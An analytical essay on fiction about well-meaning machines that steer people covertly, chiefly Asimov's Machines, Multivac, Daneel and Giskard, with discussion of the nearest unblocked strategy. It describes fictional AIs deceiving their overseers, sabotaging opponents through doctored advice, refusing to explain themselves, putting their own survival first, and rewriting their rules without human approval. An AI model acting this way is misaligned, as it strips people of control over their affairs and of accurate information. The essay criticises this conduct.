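# Fictional benevolent machines that steer humanity by subtle means

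## What these stories are about and the ideas needed to read them

A few science fiction stories are about a machine that means well, obeys the rule that limits its power, and still directs human affairs. An early one is Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), first published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. The story is set in 2052, when four computers known as the Machines plan the whole Earth's economy, one for each Region. People follow the Machines' figures voluntarily because the results are good. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces twenty thousand long tons too many, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, secretly has the Machine given the original steel data, its own answer and the actual result, and asks it to explain the discrepancy. It replies that the matter "admits of no explanation".

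The Machine has threatened nobody. Byerley still holds his office, and managers remain free to ignore its advice. It is less clear whether he and they still run the world's affairs. All stories of this kind raise the question of whether people still run their own affairs when a powerful, well-meaning machine keeps a rule against interfering. The answer depends a good deal on what one thinks the rule is for. Someone who wants it to stop the machine from bullying people will be satisfied when no bullying occurs, but someone who wants it to keep decisions in human hands may not be, because people can lose control of decisions without being bullied.

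### Guardians, channels and two kinds of rule

In this report, a *guardian* is a machine far more capable than people whose task is to protect or serve them. The closest everyday equivalent is the trustee of a child's inheritance, who knows more than the child, controls the money, and has a duty to use it for the child's good.

One family can illustrate most of the other terms. Two parents want their daughter to attend the university in their home town, but they have promised her that the choice is hers. Their promise is a *non-interference constraint*, a rule that forbids a guardian to meddle in some part of a person's life, or to do so by certain methods. Suppose they keep it to the letter. They drive her to the local university's open day, but turn out to be busy when the university in the distant city holds its own. They mention the cost of rent and offer to pay for a flat, provided it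 is nearby. They ask an aunt she admires to talk about how happy she was at the local university. In September the daughter enrols there and says, truthfully as far as she knows, that she made up her own mind.

The parents were *steering* her. Steering means bringing people to an outcome the guardian has chosen without openly forcing them. The parents reached her through three *channels*, or routes of influence: information, money and another person. Guardians in fiction can sometimes also change a mind directly, a channel no parent has.

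Steering can be hard to tell from advice. A friend who explains the merits of both universities and would be content with either is giving advice. The parents were steering, because they had already settled on the result and arranged their help to produce it. Any single conversation might sound the same in both cases, so to tell the difference the daughter would have to know what her parents would have done if she had leaned the other way.

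Rules against interference can be *means-based*, forbidding listed kinds of act whatever their results, or *effect-based*, limiting how much a person may change things for others, whatever the method. A town that wants quiet nights could use a means-based rule and ban power drills and amplified music after ten o'clock, or use an effect-based rule and set a maximum noise level at the neighbour's wall. The ban is easy to understand and enforce, but a man with a hammer can keep the whole street awake without breaking it. The noise limit covers the hammer too, but enforcing it requires a meter.

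Influence on human affairs is hard to measure. To say how far the parents changed their daughter's choice, we would have to know where she would have gone if they had stayed out of it, and nobody can observe that. An effect-based rule strict enough to catch every nudge would also forbid honest help, since good advice is supposed to change what people do. A means-based rule ("no forbidding, no threats") avoids both problems and allows the offer of the flat. Most of the guardians in these stories are bound by means-based rules or something close to them.

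### The Three Laws of Robotics

The best-known rules for machines in fiction are Asimov's Three Laws. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993) traces them to 1940, when Asimov worked them out with the magazine editor John W. Campbell. Under the First Law, a robot must not hurt a person or stand by while a person comes to harm. Under the Second, it must obey people unless that would break the First. Under the Third, it must preserve itself unless that would break either of the other two. In the stories, engineers build these laws into the robot's brain, so a robot does not decide whether to follow them.

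The First Law's clause about standing by ("or, through inaction") does more than anything else in the Laws to make the robot a guardian. Asimov wrote that he had in mind Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", which tells the reader not to kill but excuses him from taking much trouble to keep anyone alive. Without the clause, the First Law would only prohibit harming people, and a robot could obey it by staying switched off. The clause adds a duty to act, and a robot that is switched off could fail in that duty because someone somewhere may be about to get hurt. The duty also outranks obedience, so people cannot simply tell the robot to stop.

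Asimov himself wrote about robots with and without the change in "Little Lost Robot", one of the linked stories in *I, Robot* (1950). The staff of a space research station sometimes have to work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to harm them. Whenever a man does, the nearest robot rushes in to drag him out. If the field is a little stronger, the radiation wrecks the robot's brain before it reaches him. When the men argue, the robots answer that a person who can safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. The robots disregard strict orders and risk their own destruction because the First Law takes priority over obedience, the Second Law, and self-preservation, the Third. Eventually the government obtains a few robots whose First Law still bans harming people but no longer requires robots to prevent harm.

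Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, is appalled. She points out that a robot of the new kind could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, so letting go would not count as harming him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and do nothing, which the shortened law permits.

So the full law makes a robot override risks people have sensibly decided to take, while the shortened one would allow it to kill by omission. Asimov's wording sets no degree of danger below which the robot must leave people alone. Clarke points out that in the later novels the force of each law varies with the circumstances and with the robot's programming and experience, which makes the robots more sensible and their behaviour much harder for a human to predict.

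The Laws also do little to stop robots from interfering in human affairs. They forbid injury and require obedience, but they do not address persuading people, misleading them, or quietly arranging their options. A robot that thinks the truth would hurt someone may even have a duty to lie. Asimov later added a law, ranked above the other three, that protects humanity as a whole. Clarke, surveying the novels that resulted, remarks that Asimov's robot takeover differs from those of earlier writers only in that "force would be unnecessary".

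### The nearest unblocked strategy

A machine that obeys a rule can still be expected to end up close to what the rule was meant to prevent, because a goal-seeking system barred from one act tends to choose the permitted act closest to it in effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the safety of advanced AI, calls this substitute the *nearest unblocked strategy*, a term from his writing for Arbital, an online reference work.

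Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of a machine whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps with the chores. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would serve the goal better, so its programmers subtract 100 points from the score of any plan that does this. Its best plan is now to give people cocaine. The penalty rules out one plan but leaves the goal that made it attractive unchanged, so the next-best plan is very similar.

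Arbital carries the example several rounds further. The programmers ban every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and the machine considers inventing a new one. They ban it from forcing drugs on people, directly or through other machines, and it considers paying humans to do so. When they ban that too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. For the stories about guardians, the order of these plans matters most. Because the programmers ban the crudest methods first, each new rule pushes the machine further into steering, as it moves from force to money and then to persuasion.

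The argument depends on three conditions. The machine must choose its acts for their results. Its surroundings must be so complex that nobody can list every act similar to a forbidden one. In noughts and crosses one can list them, so a ban on playing in the centre square has no loophole. Finally, the people who write the rule must be unable to state in full what they value, or they would simply build that in. Human life plainly meets the last two conditions, and the author decides whether a guardian meets the first. Arbital adds that people behave in much the same way. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses that expect no penalty for obeying only its letter often switch to a practice that the ban barely fails to cover.

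Arbital proposes giving the machine a list of things it may do, which people extend carefully, instead of an ever-growing list of things it may not. One commenter on the entry largely agrees with the analysis but reasonably doubts that any sensible engineer would build a system to maximise some quantity and then patch it with exceptions, since that design looks hopeless from the start. If the commenter is right, the problem affects one way of building AI and may never arise in the others. It still applies to the stories, because several authors give their guardian nearly this design, with one overriding purpose and a short list of things it must not do.

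### Real proposals, and the choice of cases

Writers on AI have proposed real guardians too. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) argued that people might want an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would hold off the runaway growth of machine intelligence until humanity knew how to manage it. In an earlier article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he gave it a mandate to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years and a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This wording leaves room for secret acts that people would have approved of. According to Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a system safe would require first solving most of the problems that stand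 in the way of a friendly superintelligence.

The fictional guardians worth comparing share three features: the machine means well by the story's own account, a rule or settled custom binds it, and it directs people largely by indirect means. The first feature is a *stipulation*, something a story makes true by saying so. A novelist can stipulate that a machine is benevolent, though an engineer can't, and this is useful because it rules out bad motives as the cause of any harm the machine does. When a malevolent computer ruins people's lives, readers blame its motives and learn little about the rule that failed to restrain it.

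These requirements exclude open rulers, such as the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966). Colossus controls the American nuclear missiles and uses them to dictate terms to the world. It claims to act for humanity's benefit, so it might meet the first requirement. But it commands and threatens, and once it has taken power no rule restrains it, so it doesn't need to look for loopholes.

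Seven cases remain:

- the Machines, in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950);
- the robots Daneel and Giskard, in Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985) and the novels around it;
- the humanoids, in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) and its sequel *The Humanoids* (1949);
- the robot soldiers of Philip K. Dick's "The Defenders" (1953);
- the Minds, the artificial intelligences that run the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture series (1987–2012);
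- CelestAI, in *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a piece of fan fiction by an author who writes as Iceman;
- the Thunderhead, in Neal Shusterman's trilogy *Arc of a Scythe* (2016–2019).

Some of these stories fit the pattern loosely. Only the Thunderhead is explicitly barred by law from a part of human affairs. CelestAI's rule concerns consent, and the Minds of the Culture are constrained mostly by custom and one another's opinion. Williamson's humanoids begin by offering service and end as open supervisors, which makes them similar to Colossus. Dick's robots are the loosest fit, because nobody in the story has forbidden them to interfere. They have a job to do for their makers and quietly do something else. All seven stories also come from English-language writers who had to keep a plot moving, and they were chosen because they show the pattern, so they can show how a rule might fail but not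 how often.

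## Asimov's Machines: running the economy by giving advice

Before Byerley asked the Machine about the steel figures, he went to the company that built it, U.S. Robots. Vincent Silver, its director of research, told him that the Machines could not be wrong because they corrected their own errors. Silver also said that no human being could check them, which is hard to reconcile with his first answer.

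The reason lies in how his company designed them. A team of mathematicians spent several years on an artificial brain that could do one kind of calculation. They used it to design a more complicated brain, used that one to design the next, and went on this way for ten rounds. By the tenth round, nobody could follow the design, so Silver has only theory to go on when he promises that the Machines are sound. Susan Calvin, now almost seventy, remarks that perhaps roboticists should die out, since they no longer understand what they make.

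The Machines seem to do their job very well. Byerley says that war and famine have ended. The one figure for the Machines' accuracy comes from Ching Hso-lin, who runs the Eastern Region, with its 1.7 billion people, from Shanghai. He says that the past year's waste, meaning supply that exceeded or fell short of demand, was just under a tenth of one per cent of turnover. Byerley reminds him that it was nearer a thousandth of one per cent in the Machine's first years, which makes the rise nearly a hundredfold. Ching isn't worried, because he expects more mistakes as the business becomes more complicated. In a decade the Machine has helped to expand the Region's yeast industry, its main source of food, twentyfold. There are now two thousand strains, many with their own special diet, and the public's tastes keep changing. Most people would accept his explanation if Silver had not said that the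 Machines don't make mistakes.

The Machines hold no office and command no police. The First Law forbids them to injure anyone, and they cannot make a manager follow their advice. Their influence comes from everyone's habit of asking for it. Ching calls his own post largely a sinecure. Lincoln Ngoma, his counterpart in the Tropic Region, thinks of the Machine as a labour-saving device that his people could manage without, though he also says, "We do what it says." Byerley observes that it hardly matters any more who owns a factory, since any owner would run it as the Machine directed. The Machines can therefore act only through the information they give, and the First Law, which restricts the means they may use, places very few limits on what an answer may contain.

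### The Society for Humanity's run of bad luck

Byerley tours the four Regions looking for an explanation. He accepts Silver's word that the Machines are in order. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, convinces him that nobody can feed them false data, because a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with its other data. If someone told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to plan the harvest. Byerley sees only one possibility left, that the Machines are giving the right answers and somebody is ignoring them.

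Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men, mostly Northerners, who hate taking instructions from a computer. He believes its members are disobeying on purpose, so that errors pile up, the public loses faith in the Machines and some group can start seizing power again, as in the age of wars. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make every future executive swear that he does not belong to it. He admits that this would restrict some civil liberties.

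Calvin points out that the members have all done badly. She tells him that he has it backwards, and that the Machines are causing these small troubles themselves to get rid of people who threaten them. She covers this in a few sentences, and Asimov never shows a Machine doing any of it, so a reader has to infer the methods from the details of each case.

Five directors of World Steel belong to the Society. The company has a surplus of twenty thousand tons, and Calvin says the directors are losing their grip on the industry or soon will. The Machine would bring this about by giving them a figure that leads to a surplus once they have handled it in their usual way.

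Rama Vrasayana, another member, managed a plant in the East that extracted iodine from brine. One of the Machine's chief tasks is to say how many plants an area can support, so that they don't ruin one another. But it allowed a rival with a more efficient process to open in the same city, and it never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. His plant went into receivership, and he took a job as an engineer in the new one, with less pay and authority. Ching isn't surprised by the rival plant, since the new process is spreading everywhere, but he is surprised that the Machine gave no warning. If Calvin is right, the Machine deliberately ruined Vrasayana by withholding it.

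Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal when part of it caved in. Nobody died, as far as Ngoma remembers. Officials then ran Villafranca's data through the Machine again and got different answers from the ones he had used, which ignored the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut. Villafranca swore that the Machine had given a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. Ngoma put this down to human nature and offered him a subordinate post, which he refused. On Calvin's account, he may well have been telling the truth, and the Machine gave a false answer followed by a true one. This is the ugliest of the four cases, because the true answer also put the blame on Villafranca, and people who never doubt the Machine had no reason to believe him.

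The mercury mines at Almaden in Spain belonged to Consolidated Cinnabar, a Northern company with at least one Society member involved. Output had been falling since spring. Madame Szegeczowska, who heads the European Region, suspects that the company had stopped consulting the Machine. She reports that the recent irregularities have made Spain restless and that the company is selling the mines to a group of Spaniards, whom she trusts to follow the Machine better. The Machine would have used market pressure and public feeling to bring about the change of owner.

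The layoffs of a few thousand people at the Tientsin hydroponics works, which grow yeast for food, fit less well than the other items on Byerley's list. Nobody connects the works with the Society, and Calvin leaves them out of her account. Ching's explanation, that demand for particular yeasts keeps shifting, would be enough to account for the layoffs. Either some of the errors are ordinary errors, or the Machines' campaign has also put bystanders out of work.

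### Correcting for disobedience

Calvin first argues that the sabotage Byerley fears cannot work. Whenever a manager departs from the Machine's advice, the Machine adds the departure to its data. It learns how far he tends to stray and in which direction, and adjusts its next answer just enough that his disobedience leads to the right result.

Some numbers show how this would go. Suppose the economy needs 1,000 tons of steel from a factory whose manager resents the Machine and always makes 20 per cent less than it advises. If it asks for 1,000 tons, it gets 800. So it divides the target by the share of its advice that he carries out:

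1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 1,250

He makes 20 per cent less than 1,250, which is 1,000. He believes he has defied the Machine, but the economy has exactly the steel it needed.

Real managers are less regular. If his shortfall averages 20 per cent with a monthly standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it falls between 15 and 25 per cent in roughly two months out of three. The Machine still advises 1,250 tons and gets 1,000 on average, but output now has a standard deviation of 1,000 × 0.05 / 0.8 = 62.5 tons. Without the correction, output would average 800 tons with a standard deviation of 50. The correction therefore removes an average error of 200 tons and adds 12.5 tons to the standard deviation.

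The part of his disobedience that the Machine can predict therefore has no effect on the outcome. Only the unpredictable part matters, and it mostly averages out across many factories. With a hundred such managers acting independently, total output averages 100,000 tons with a standard deviation of 625 tons, well under one per cent of the total. Their deviations would no longer cancel out if they agreed to misbehave together in a way the Machine had not foreseen. A society of factory heads could do that, which gives the Machines some reason to treat it as a greater threat than the same men disobeying separately.

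If the manager finds out, the simplest thing he can do is obey. He makes the full 1,250 tons, which is 250 too many, because the Machine had raised its figure to allow for him falling short. World Steel reported a surplus, though Asimov does not make this connection. If the manager keeps obeying, the Machine will detect the change and bring its figure back to 1,000.

A manager determined to make 800 tons, whatever the advice, is harder for the Machine to steer. When he makes 36 per cent less than the advised 1,250, it raises its figure to about 1,560. He makes 800 again, and it raises the figure to about 1,950. The figure keeps rising without changing his output, so the Machine has to get the missing 200 tons from another factory. A manager could also toss a coin each month, making the full amount on heads and 40 per cent less on tails. His average shortfall is still 20 per cent, so the Machine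 still advises 1,250, but each month it gets either 1,250 tons or 750, never the 1,000 it needs.

So the correction works on a hostile manager only while he doesn't know about it. It also turns the advice into steering. He takes 1,250 tons to be what the Machine thinks his factory should make. The Machine actually thinks it should make 1,000, and says 1,250 because that number will get him to make 1,000.

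Researchers have worked on the same problem for real systems. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) gives a way to compute recommendations that allow in advance for people who follow only some of them, such as a doctor advised by an algorithm. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of giving no advice. Its system takes into account how likely a person is to follow its advice, and learns to give it only at the moments that matter most. A hospital could probably tell its doctors about either method without making it less effective because, unlike the steel manager, a doctor who departs from advice out of habit or judgment doesn't want to defeat the adjustment.

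### Letting opponents fail

In the same conversation Calvin makes a second claim, which she does not separate from the first, that the Machines intended the economy's failures. Correcting for disobedience explains why the Society cannot damage the economy, but not why the economy has been going wrong. If a thousand tons are needed and the correction succeeds, a thousand tons are produced and there is no error to notice. Calvin therefore needs the second claim to explain the steel surplus, the late canal and the mercury shortage.

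Both methods rely on the Machine predicting that the manager will cut its figure by 20 per cent. It can allow for the cut and hit the target, or it can advise 1,500 tons, get 1,200, and leave him to explain to his directors why he has 200 tons that nobody will buy. Correction only cancels the effect of what he does at work, while letting him fail removes him from the job. The second method can also work on a manager who obeys. Villafranca, by his own account, did exactly as the Machine told him and still lost his post.

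The Machines may not injure their opponents and have no power to dismiss them. Letting an opponent's enterprise fail is the available act closest in effect to firing him, which makes it a clear case of the nearest unblocked strategy.

### How the Laws come out satisfied

If Calvin is right, the Machines always obey the Three Laws, but she has to stretch the First Law to show it. As U.S. Robots wrote it, the law protects each human being. Calvin argues that because the Machines work for all humanity, the law forbids them to harm humanity or let humanity come to harm. She also allows a Machine to harm an individual, though no more than minimally and only to save a greater number, an exception that the original wording does not contain. In later novels, Asimov turned the idea of protecting humanity into a separate law, the Zeroth.

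The people known to have lost out suffer little. Vrasayana still has a salary, his workers found other jobs easily, and Villafranca could have stayed on at a lower rank. The cave-in is harder to count as minimal harm. If the Machine gave Villafranca an answer it knew would bring down the side of a canal, it was relying on its own forecast that nobody would be underneath. The Machines seem to accept a far greater risk than the one the robots in "Little Lost Robot" destroyed themselves to prevent.

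The Second Law requires obedience, yet the Machine refused when Byerley asked it for an explanation. Silver suggested that it might have lacked the data, which he thought unlikely, or that the First Law might have prevented it from admitting that any answer of its own could harm a person. Calvin thinks that it had an explanation and would not admit it. She says that learning that the Machines are directing humanity's future might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, and a Machine must not make people unhappy.

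Calvin has met this reasoning before. In "Liar!" (1941), set thirty-one years earlier, U.S. Robots accidentally builds a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. Calvin is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie tells her that the colleague loves her too. The mathematician Peter Bogert hopes to become director, and Herbie tells him that the old director has resigned and that Bogert is next in line. Both claims are false, and the colleague is about to marry someone else. Calvin realises that Herbie tells people what they hope to hear because he can see their disappointment and must count it as harm. She then drives him mad by confronting him with a question that will hurt people whether or not he answers it.

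Like Herbie, the Machine hides the truth out of kindness, but it does so for all of humanity and much more successfully. Herbie's lies lasted a few days, until a wedding announcement and an angry director exposed them, while the Machine has said almost nothing that anyone could check. Calvin, whose feelings Herbie had lied to spare, called him a liar and destroyed him in 2021, but in 2052 she thinks the Machine's silence may be for the best.

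Self-preservation comes last among the Laws, below obedience, but Calvin argues that the Machines must put it first. She says that economic upheaval harms humanity most, and that the destruction of the Machines is what is most likely to cause it. The First Law therefore requires the Machines to protect themselves for humanity's sake. A Machine that thinks humanity needs it to survive has a duty to refuse an order to switch itself off, which a robot that merely valued its own survival would have to obey.

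### A guess that nobody confirms

Byerley objects twice that Calvin cannot know any of this. She replies that it is a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Earlier that evening she had told him this experience was almost useless here, because the Machines are so specialised that the Laws have little room to conflict in them. Five years later, telling the story to a reporter, she describes it as the time she "found out all the truth". Asimov reports nothing in between that would have confirmed her guess.

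The facts Byerley collected fit his own theory about as well as Calvin's, since both predict Society members wherever something has gone wrong. The missing warning to Vrasayana favours Calvin's theory, and so does Villafranca's protest, if he was honest. Szegeczowska's doubts about Consolidated Cinnabar favour Byerley's. Mackenzie offers a duller explanation, that the Machines can't know everything because some knowledge never gets written down. Expert cotton buyers grade a bale by feeling and even licking a tuft, but they can't explain how they do it, so there is no data to feed into a Machine. On this view, these are errors that even a very good tool would make.

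All four cases involve members of a small society, which would be a remarkable coincidence, but Byerley chose which cases to describe and mentions that there are more of the same sort. He checked whether people whose projects had failed were members, but he doesn't say how members' other businesses are doing. If most of them are thriving, that would count against Calvin's theory, although she could answer that the Machines had judged those men harmless. She already treats the Machines' refusal to explain as evidence for her view, and it is hard to think of anything they could do that she would have to count against it.

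Calvin tells the reporter that she believes Byerley was a robot, but he had his body atomised, so nobody will ever prove it. If she is right about him too, a robot held the highest human office in the world, and Calvin, who approved of the Machines, was the only human in the room that evening.

### Whether humanity ever had a say

Byerley points out that if Calvin's account is true, the Society is right and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers, "It never had any, really." People were always at the mercy of climate, war, and economic and social forces they did not understand. The Machines do understand these forces. So, as she sees it, people have lost no control they ever had, and they are now governed by Machines that mean well instead of by blind forces. Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, because from now on every war can be avoided.

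Byerley's own view of history supports her, since it implies that kings and generals decided much less than they thought. Earlier that evening he had described four centuries of wars over dynasties, religion, colonies and economic systems. Each had seemed inevitable at the time, he said, and none had settled anything by force. Europe never became wholly Catholic or wholly Protestant, and eventually hardly anyone minded, because new industries and nations had given people other things to fight about.

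But being subject to the weather differs from being subject to an agent with a plan, because the agent can adjust to what people do. In an ordinary market, if the steel manager makes 200 tons less, there are 200 tons less until somebody responds. Under the Machine, his decision has no effect, because the Machine allowed for it before he made it. A farmer who studies the climate and digs a well will have more water, since the drought won't last longer to make up for it. People have long gained ground on natural forces by learning how they work, and Ngoma boasts that the Tropics have wiped out the tsetse fly and watered the deserts. The Machine gains the same kind of advantage over the manager by learning how he usually behaves.

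The philosopher Philip Pettit draws the line in a similar place. He is a leading figure in the revival of the republican idea of liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit distinguishes natural obstacles from the control of another agent. An illness or a flooded road may leave a person unable to do something, but only another agent's control makes the choice itself unfree, even if that agent never interferes. In his example, every door in front of a person is open, but a doorkeeper could shut any of them at will, so the person goes where he likes with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit notes that for the Romans, a slave with a kindly master was still a slave. He also counts deception as a hindrance, since someone who misunderstands an option isn't really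 free to choose it.

By this standard Calvin's Machines dominate everybody. Most managers have presumably never had a doctored answer, but only as long as the Machine continues to consider them harmless. Villafranca, if he told the truth, chose an option that the Machine had misrepresented to him. Calvin tells Byerley that if he tries to ban the Society, he will run into trouble at every turn. She doesn't say why the Machines would obstruct a measure meant to protect them. Perhaps a purge would hurt more people than their own quieter methods. Whatever the reason, the head of the world government would find his ban blocked and never learn who had blocked it.

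Calvin's side has a good reply, based on Pettit's own earlier definition. In his 1997 book *Republicanism* he wrote that one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere "on an arbitrary basis". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* explains that such a power can act at will, without answering for what it does, giving reasons or having to consider the interests of the people under it. A kindly master may stop being kind, but the Machines can't, because the First Law is part of their construction and requires them to consider people's interests.

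Calvin could add that before the Machines, people were at the mercy of the weather, of wars that other people started, and of employers who could ruin a man out of spite. The members of the Society run factories and whole industries, and they dislike the Machines partly because the Machines limit what they can do. If they lose power, many workers may have fewer masters than before.

The reply deals with the fear that a guardian will turn cruel, and it might be enough if the only alternative to the Machines were another century of world wars. But the Machines still answer to no one, give no reasons, and decide for themselves what people's interests are. Calvin says that humanity's good may lie in a farming civilisation with fewer people, a rigid caste system, or complete anarchy, and that the Machines will take us there, preferably without telling us, because we would resist. A law that obliges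 a guardian to serve people's good does not protect them when they disagree with it about what that good is. The four Machines also don't keep one another in check. Calvin mentions that each treats the other three as reliable in its own calculations, so an error or a hidden purpose in one would pass into the rest.

Asimov later gave the complaint to a character who lives in such a world. In "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975, reprinted in Creative Computing, 1976), the world is under the care of Multivac, a giant computer that appears in more than a dozen of his stories. When someone reminds a woman named Noreen that people now live long, secure and happy lives, she replies, "We live worthlessly now." She doesn't want to return to the twentieth century, but she thinks people could run the farms, mines and factories well enough themselves and would improve with practice, and that more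 help will "soften us to death". Elsewhere in the story, a character defends having suggested "the breeding of a more contented humanity", which would end the disagreement by changing the people who disagree.

If Noreen is right that care itself can harm people, Calvin's extended version of the First Law would require the Machines to withdraw. Asimov's main future history has no Machine-run Earth after this story, and the fan site Asimov Reviews assumes that the Machines eventually turned themselves off for humanity's sake.

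### Multivac and the boy with the lever

Asimov had already shown Multivac steering people through its answers in *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), where the reader sees it happen. Multivac fills all of Washington and directs the Earth's economy. It holds a file on each of four billion people and predicts every day who is likely to commit a crime, so that officers can step in first. People trust it completely, and in return for giving up their privacy they may ask it any personal question at a public booth and receive the best answer available.

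Multivac reports a 12.3 per cent chance of a crime that nobody has ever attempted, its own destruction, and names Joseph Manners as the suspect. Two officials, Ali Othman and his assistant, hide this from their chief, an elected politician who would panic. The probability rises when they have Manners watched, reaches 17.3 per cent when they confine him to his house, and reaches 22.4 per cent when they arrest him. Manners truthfully swears that he has planned nothing.

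The danger is his sixteen-year-old son, Ben. Multivac keeps no separate file on anyone under eighteen, so its warning about the father also covered the boy, and the officers let him leave the house. He goes to a booth and asks how he can help his father. Multivac sends him to Washington, tells him what to say to the guards and describes a small lever that he must pull when a light turns red. Ben can't see what this has to do with his question, but he has never known Multivac to be wrong. Men seize him at the controls just before he pulls the lever. Pulling it would have burned out enough circuits that repairs would have taken a month, and the government and the economy would have collapsed in the meantime.

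Othman works out that Multivac had planned all of it. It chose the family because Ben looks exactly like a page who works there. It accused the father so that officers would arrest him, expecting the arrest to send the boy to a booth. Multivac gave forecasts and answers, and forced nobody. The officers believed they were preventing the crime, but each step they took against the father brought it closer.

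Two standing instructions exposed Multivac's plan. It had to report the rising probability of its own destruction, and it had to keep a record of what it told Ben, which the officers found within about an hour of his leaving the booth. A rule against injuring people would not have exposed the plan, since it didn't require anyone to be hurt. The Machine that refused to explain itself to Byerley appears to have had no such disclosure rules. Othman says that with practice Multivac will learn to hide some facts and leave others out of the record, and that sooner or later it will succeed.

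His chief asks why the computer would do such a thing. Othman thinks it is tired after fifty years of carrying everyone's troubles, and he offers to test this. He questions the computer directly, as Byerley did about the steel figures, by typing in something no one has ever asked it: what it wants more than anything else. This time an answer comes back, on a small card that reads "I want to die."

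## Asimov's Daneel and Giskard: a law to protect humanity as a whole

Susan Calvin could only guess that the Machines had widened the First Law to cover humanity as a whole. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Daneel and Giskard work out the wider law themselves and act on it, so the reader sees both their reasoning and its consequences.

The novel takes place long after Calvin's time. Fifty planets belong to the Spacers, long-lived people who depend on robots and look down on Earth. Earth has far more people than all the Spacer worlds combined, and its emigrants, called Settlers, have begun to colonise other planets. R. Daneel Olivaw (the "R." stands for robot) looks exactly like a man and once worked with Elijah Baley, a human detective from Earth. Baley has been dead for nearly two centuries. Daneel's friend R. Giskard Reventlov looks like an ordinary metal robot, but he can read and alter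 minds, and he has told only Daneel about this.

Kelden Amadiro, a Spacer roboticist who has hated Earth for centuries, and his apprentice Levular Mandamus plan to make the planet uninhabitable with a device that speeds up the natural radioactive decay in its crust. Giskard senses that a catastrophe is coming but says, "I can only follow the Laws." The First Law requires robots to prevent harm, but it also forbids them to injure Amadiro. Asimov had explained in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) that harm a robot does usually counts for more than harm it fails to prevent.

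### How the robots reach the new law

Daneel and Giskard take their first step towards a new law on the Spacer planet Solaria, where the local robots treat people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent. These robots attack visitors without breaking the First Law as they understand it. Daneel and Giskard see that a designer can change whom the Law protects by changing the definition of a human. Daneel starts to suggest that robots might, under proper conditions, change the Laws themselves, but the idea strains his brain so badly that he can't finish the sentence. Giskard tells him in a faint voice to go no further.

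On his deathbed, Baley compared a human life to one thread in a tapestry and asked Daneel to keep his mind on the tapestry. He was consoling Daneel, who might have been damaged by watching him die. Daneel turns this consolation into a rule that a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. He adopts the rule without any human installing or approving it. He calls it the Zeroth Law because it comes before the First, and each of the old laws now applies only where it does not conflict with the new one.

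Extending the First Law from persons to humanity is a bigger change than it seems. Harming everybody is plainly worse than harming one person, but the First Law as written forbids a robot to injure anyone, regardless of how many people that would save. Clarke points out that under a strict reading, a robot would have to protect one person even if that put the survival of the whole species at risk. Under the Zeroth Law, a robot may injure Amadiro to save Earth, and most people would probably want it to.

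"Humanity" can mean two things, and Clarke finds both in the tapestry metaphor. If it means all individual people, the law mostly requires a robot to count them. If it means something distinct from them, as a state is distinct from its citizens, a robot could benefit humanity while making most living people worse off. The law also puts humanity first without specifying how likely or serious a threat must be. Read strictly, it would justify doing definite harm to a person to avert a slight risk to humanity.

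Vasilia Aliena, a human roboticist, objects as soon as Daneel states the law to her. She says one can point to a person and see an injury, but nobody can point to humanity. Daneel later replies that a mind-reader can detect the hum of all the minds on Earth, and in principle that of the whole Galaxy. This shows that humanity exists, which Vasilia could easily grant, but not what would be good for it. A contented hum might come from people who had given up everything they once cared about.

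Giskard also doubts Daneel's Zeroth Law, because the First Law deals with individuals and certainties while Daneel's deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke thinks the First Law is less certain than Giskard says, since a robot must also estimate probabilities when it protects one person, but he agrees that estimating them for large groups is far harder. To obey the Zeroth Law, a robot needs a forecast of what will happen to humanity, perhaps over centuries, and a standard for judging whether the result is good, but Giskard has neither when he has to decide.

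### The decision about Earth

The robots catch Amadiro and Mandamus on Earth, at the site of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Amadiro wants the planet to become deadly within years, while most of its people are still there. Giskard relies on the Zeroth Law to alter Amadiro's brain and stop him, which strains Giskard's brain. Mandamus then says that he always meant to spread the process over many decades. Giskard lets him set the device to take 150 years and start it, then removes his memory of it.

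Giskard believes that the slow poisoning of Earth will force people to leave, that leaving will make humanity vigorous again, and that their descendants will fill the Galaxy and form a single empire. But he has allowed enormous harm to individuals for a benefit he can only predict, and the doubt destroys him. Before his brain fails, he gives Daneel his power over minds.

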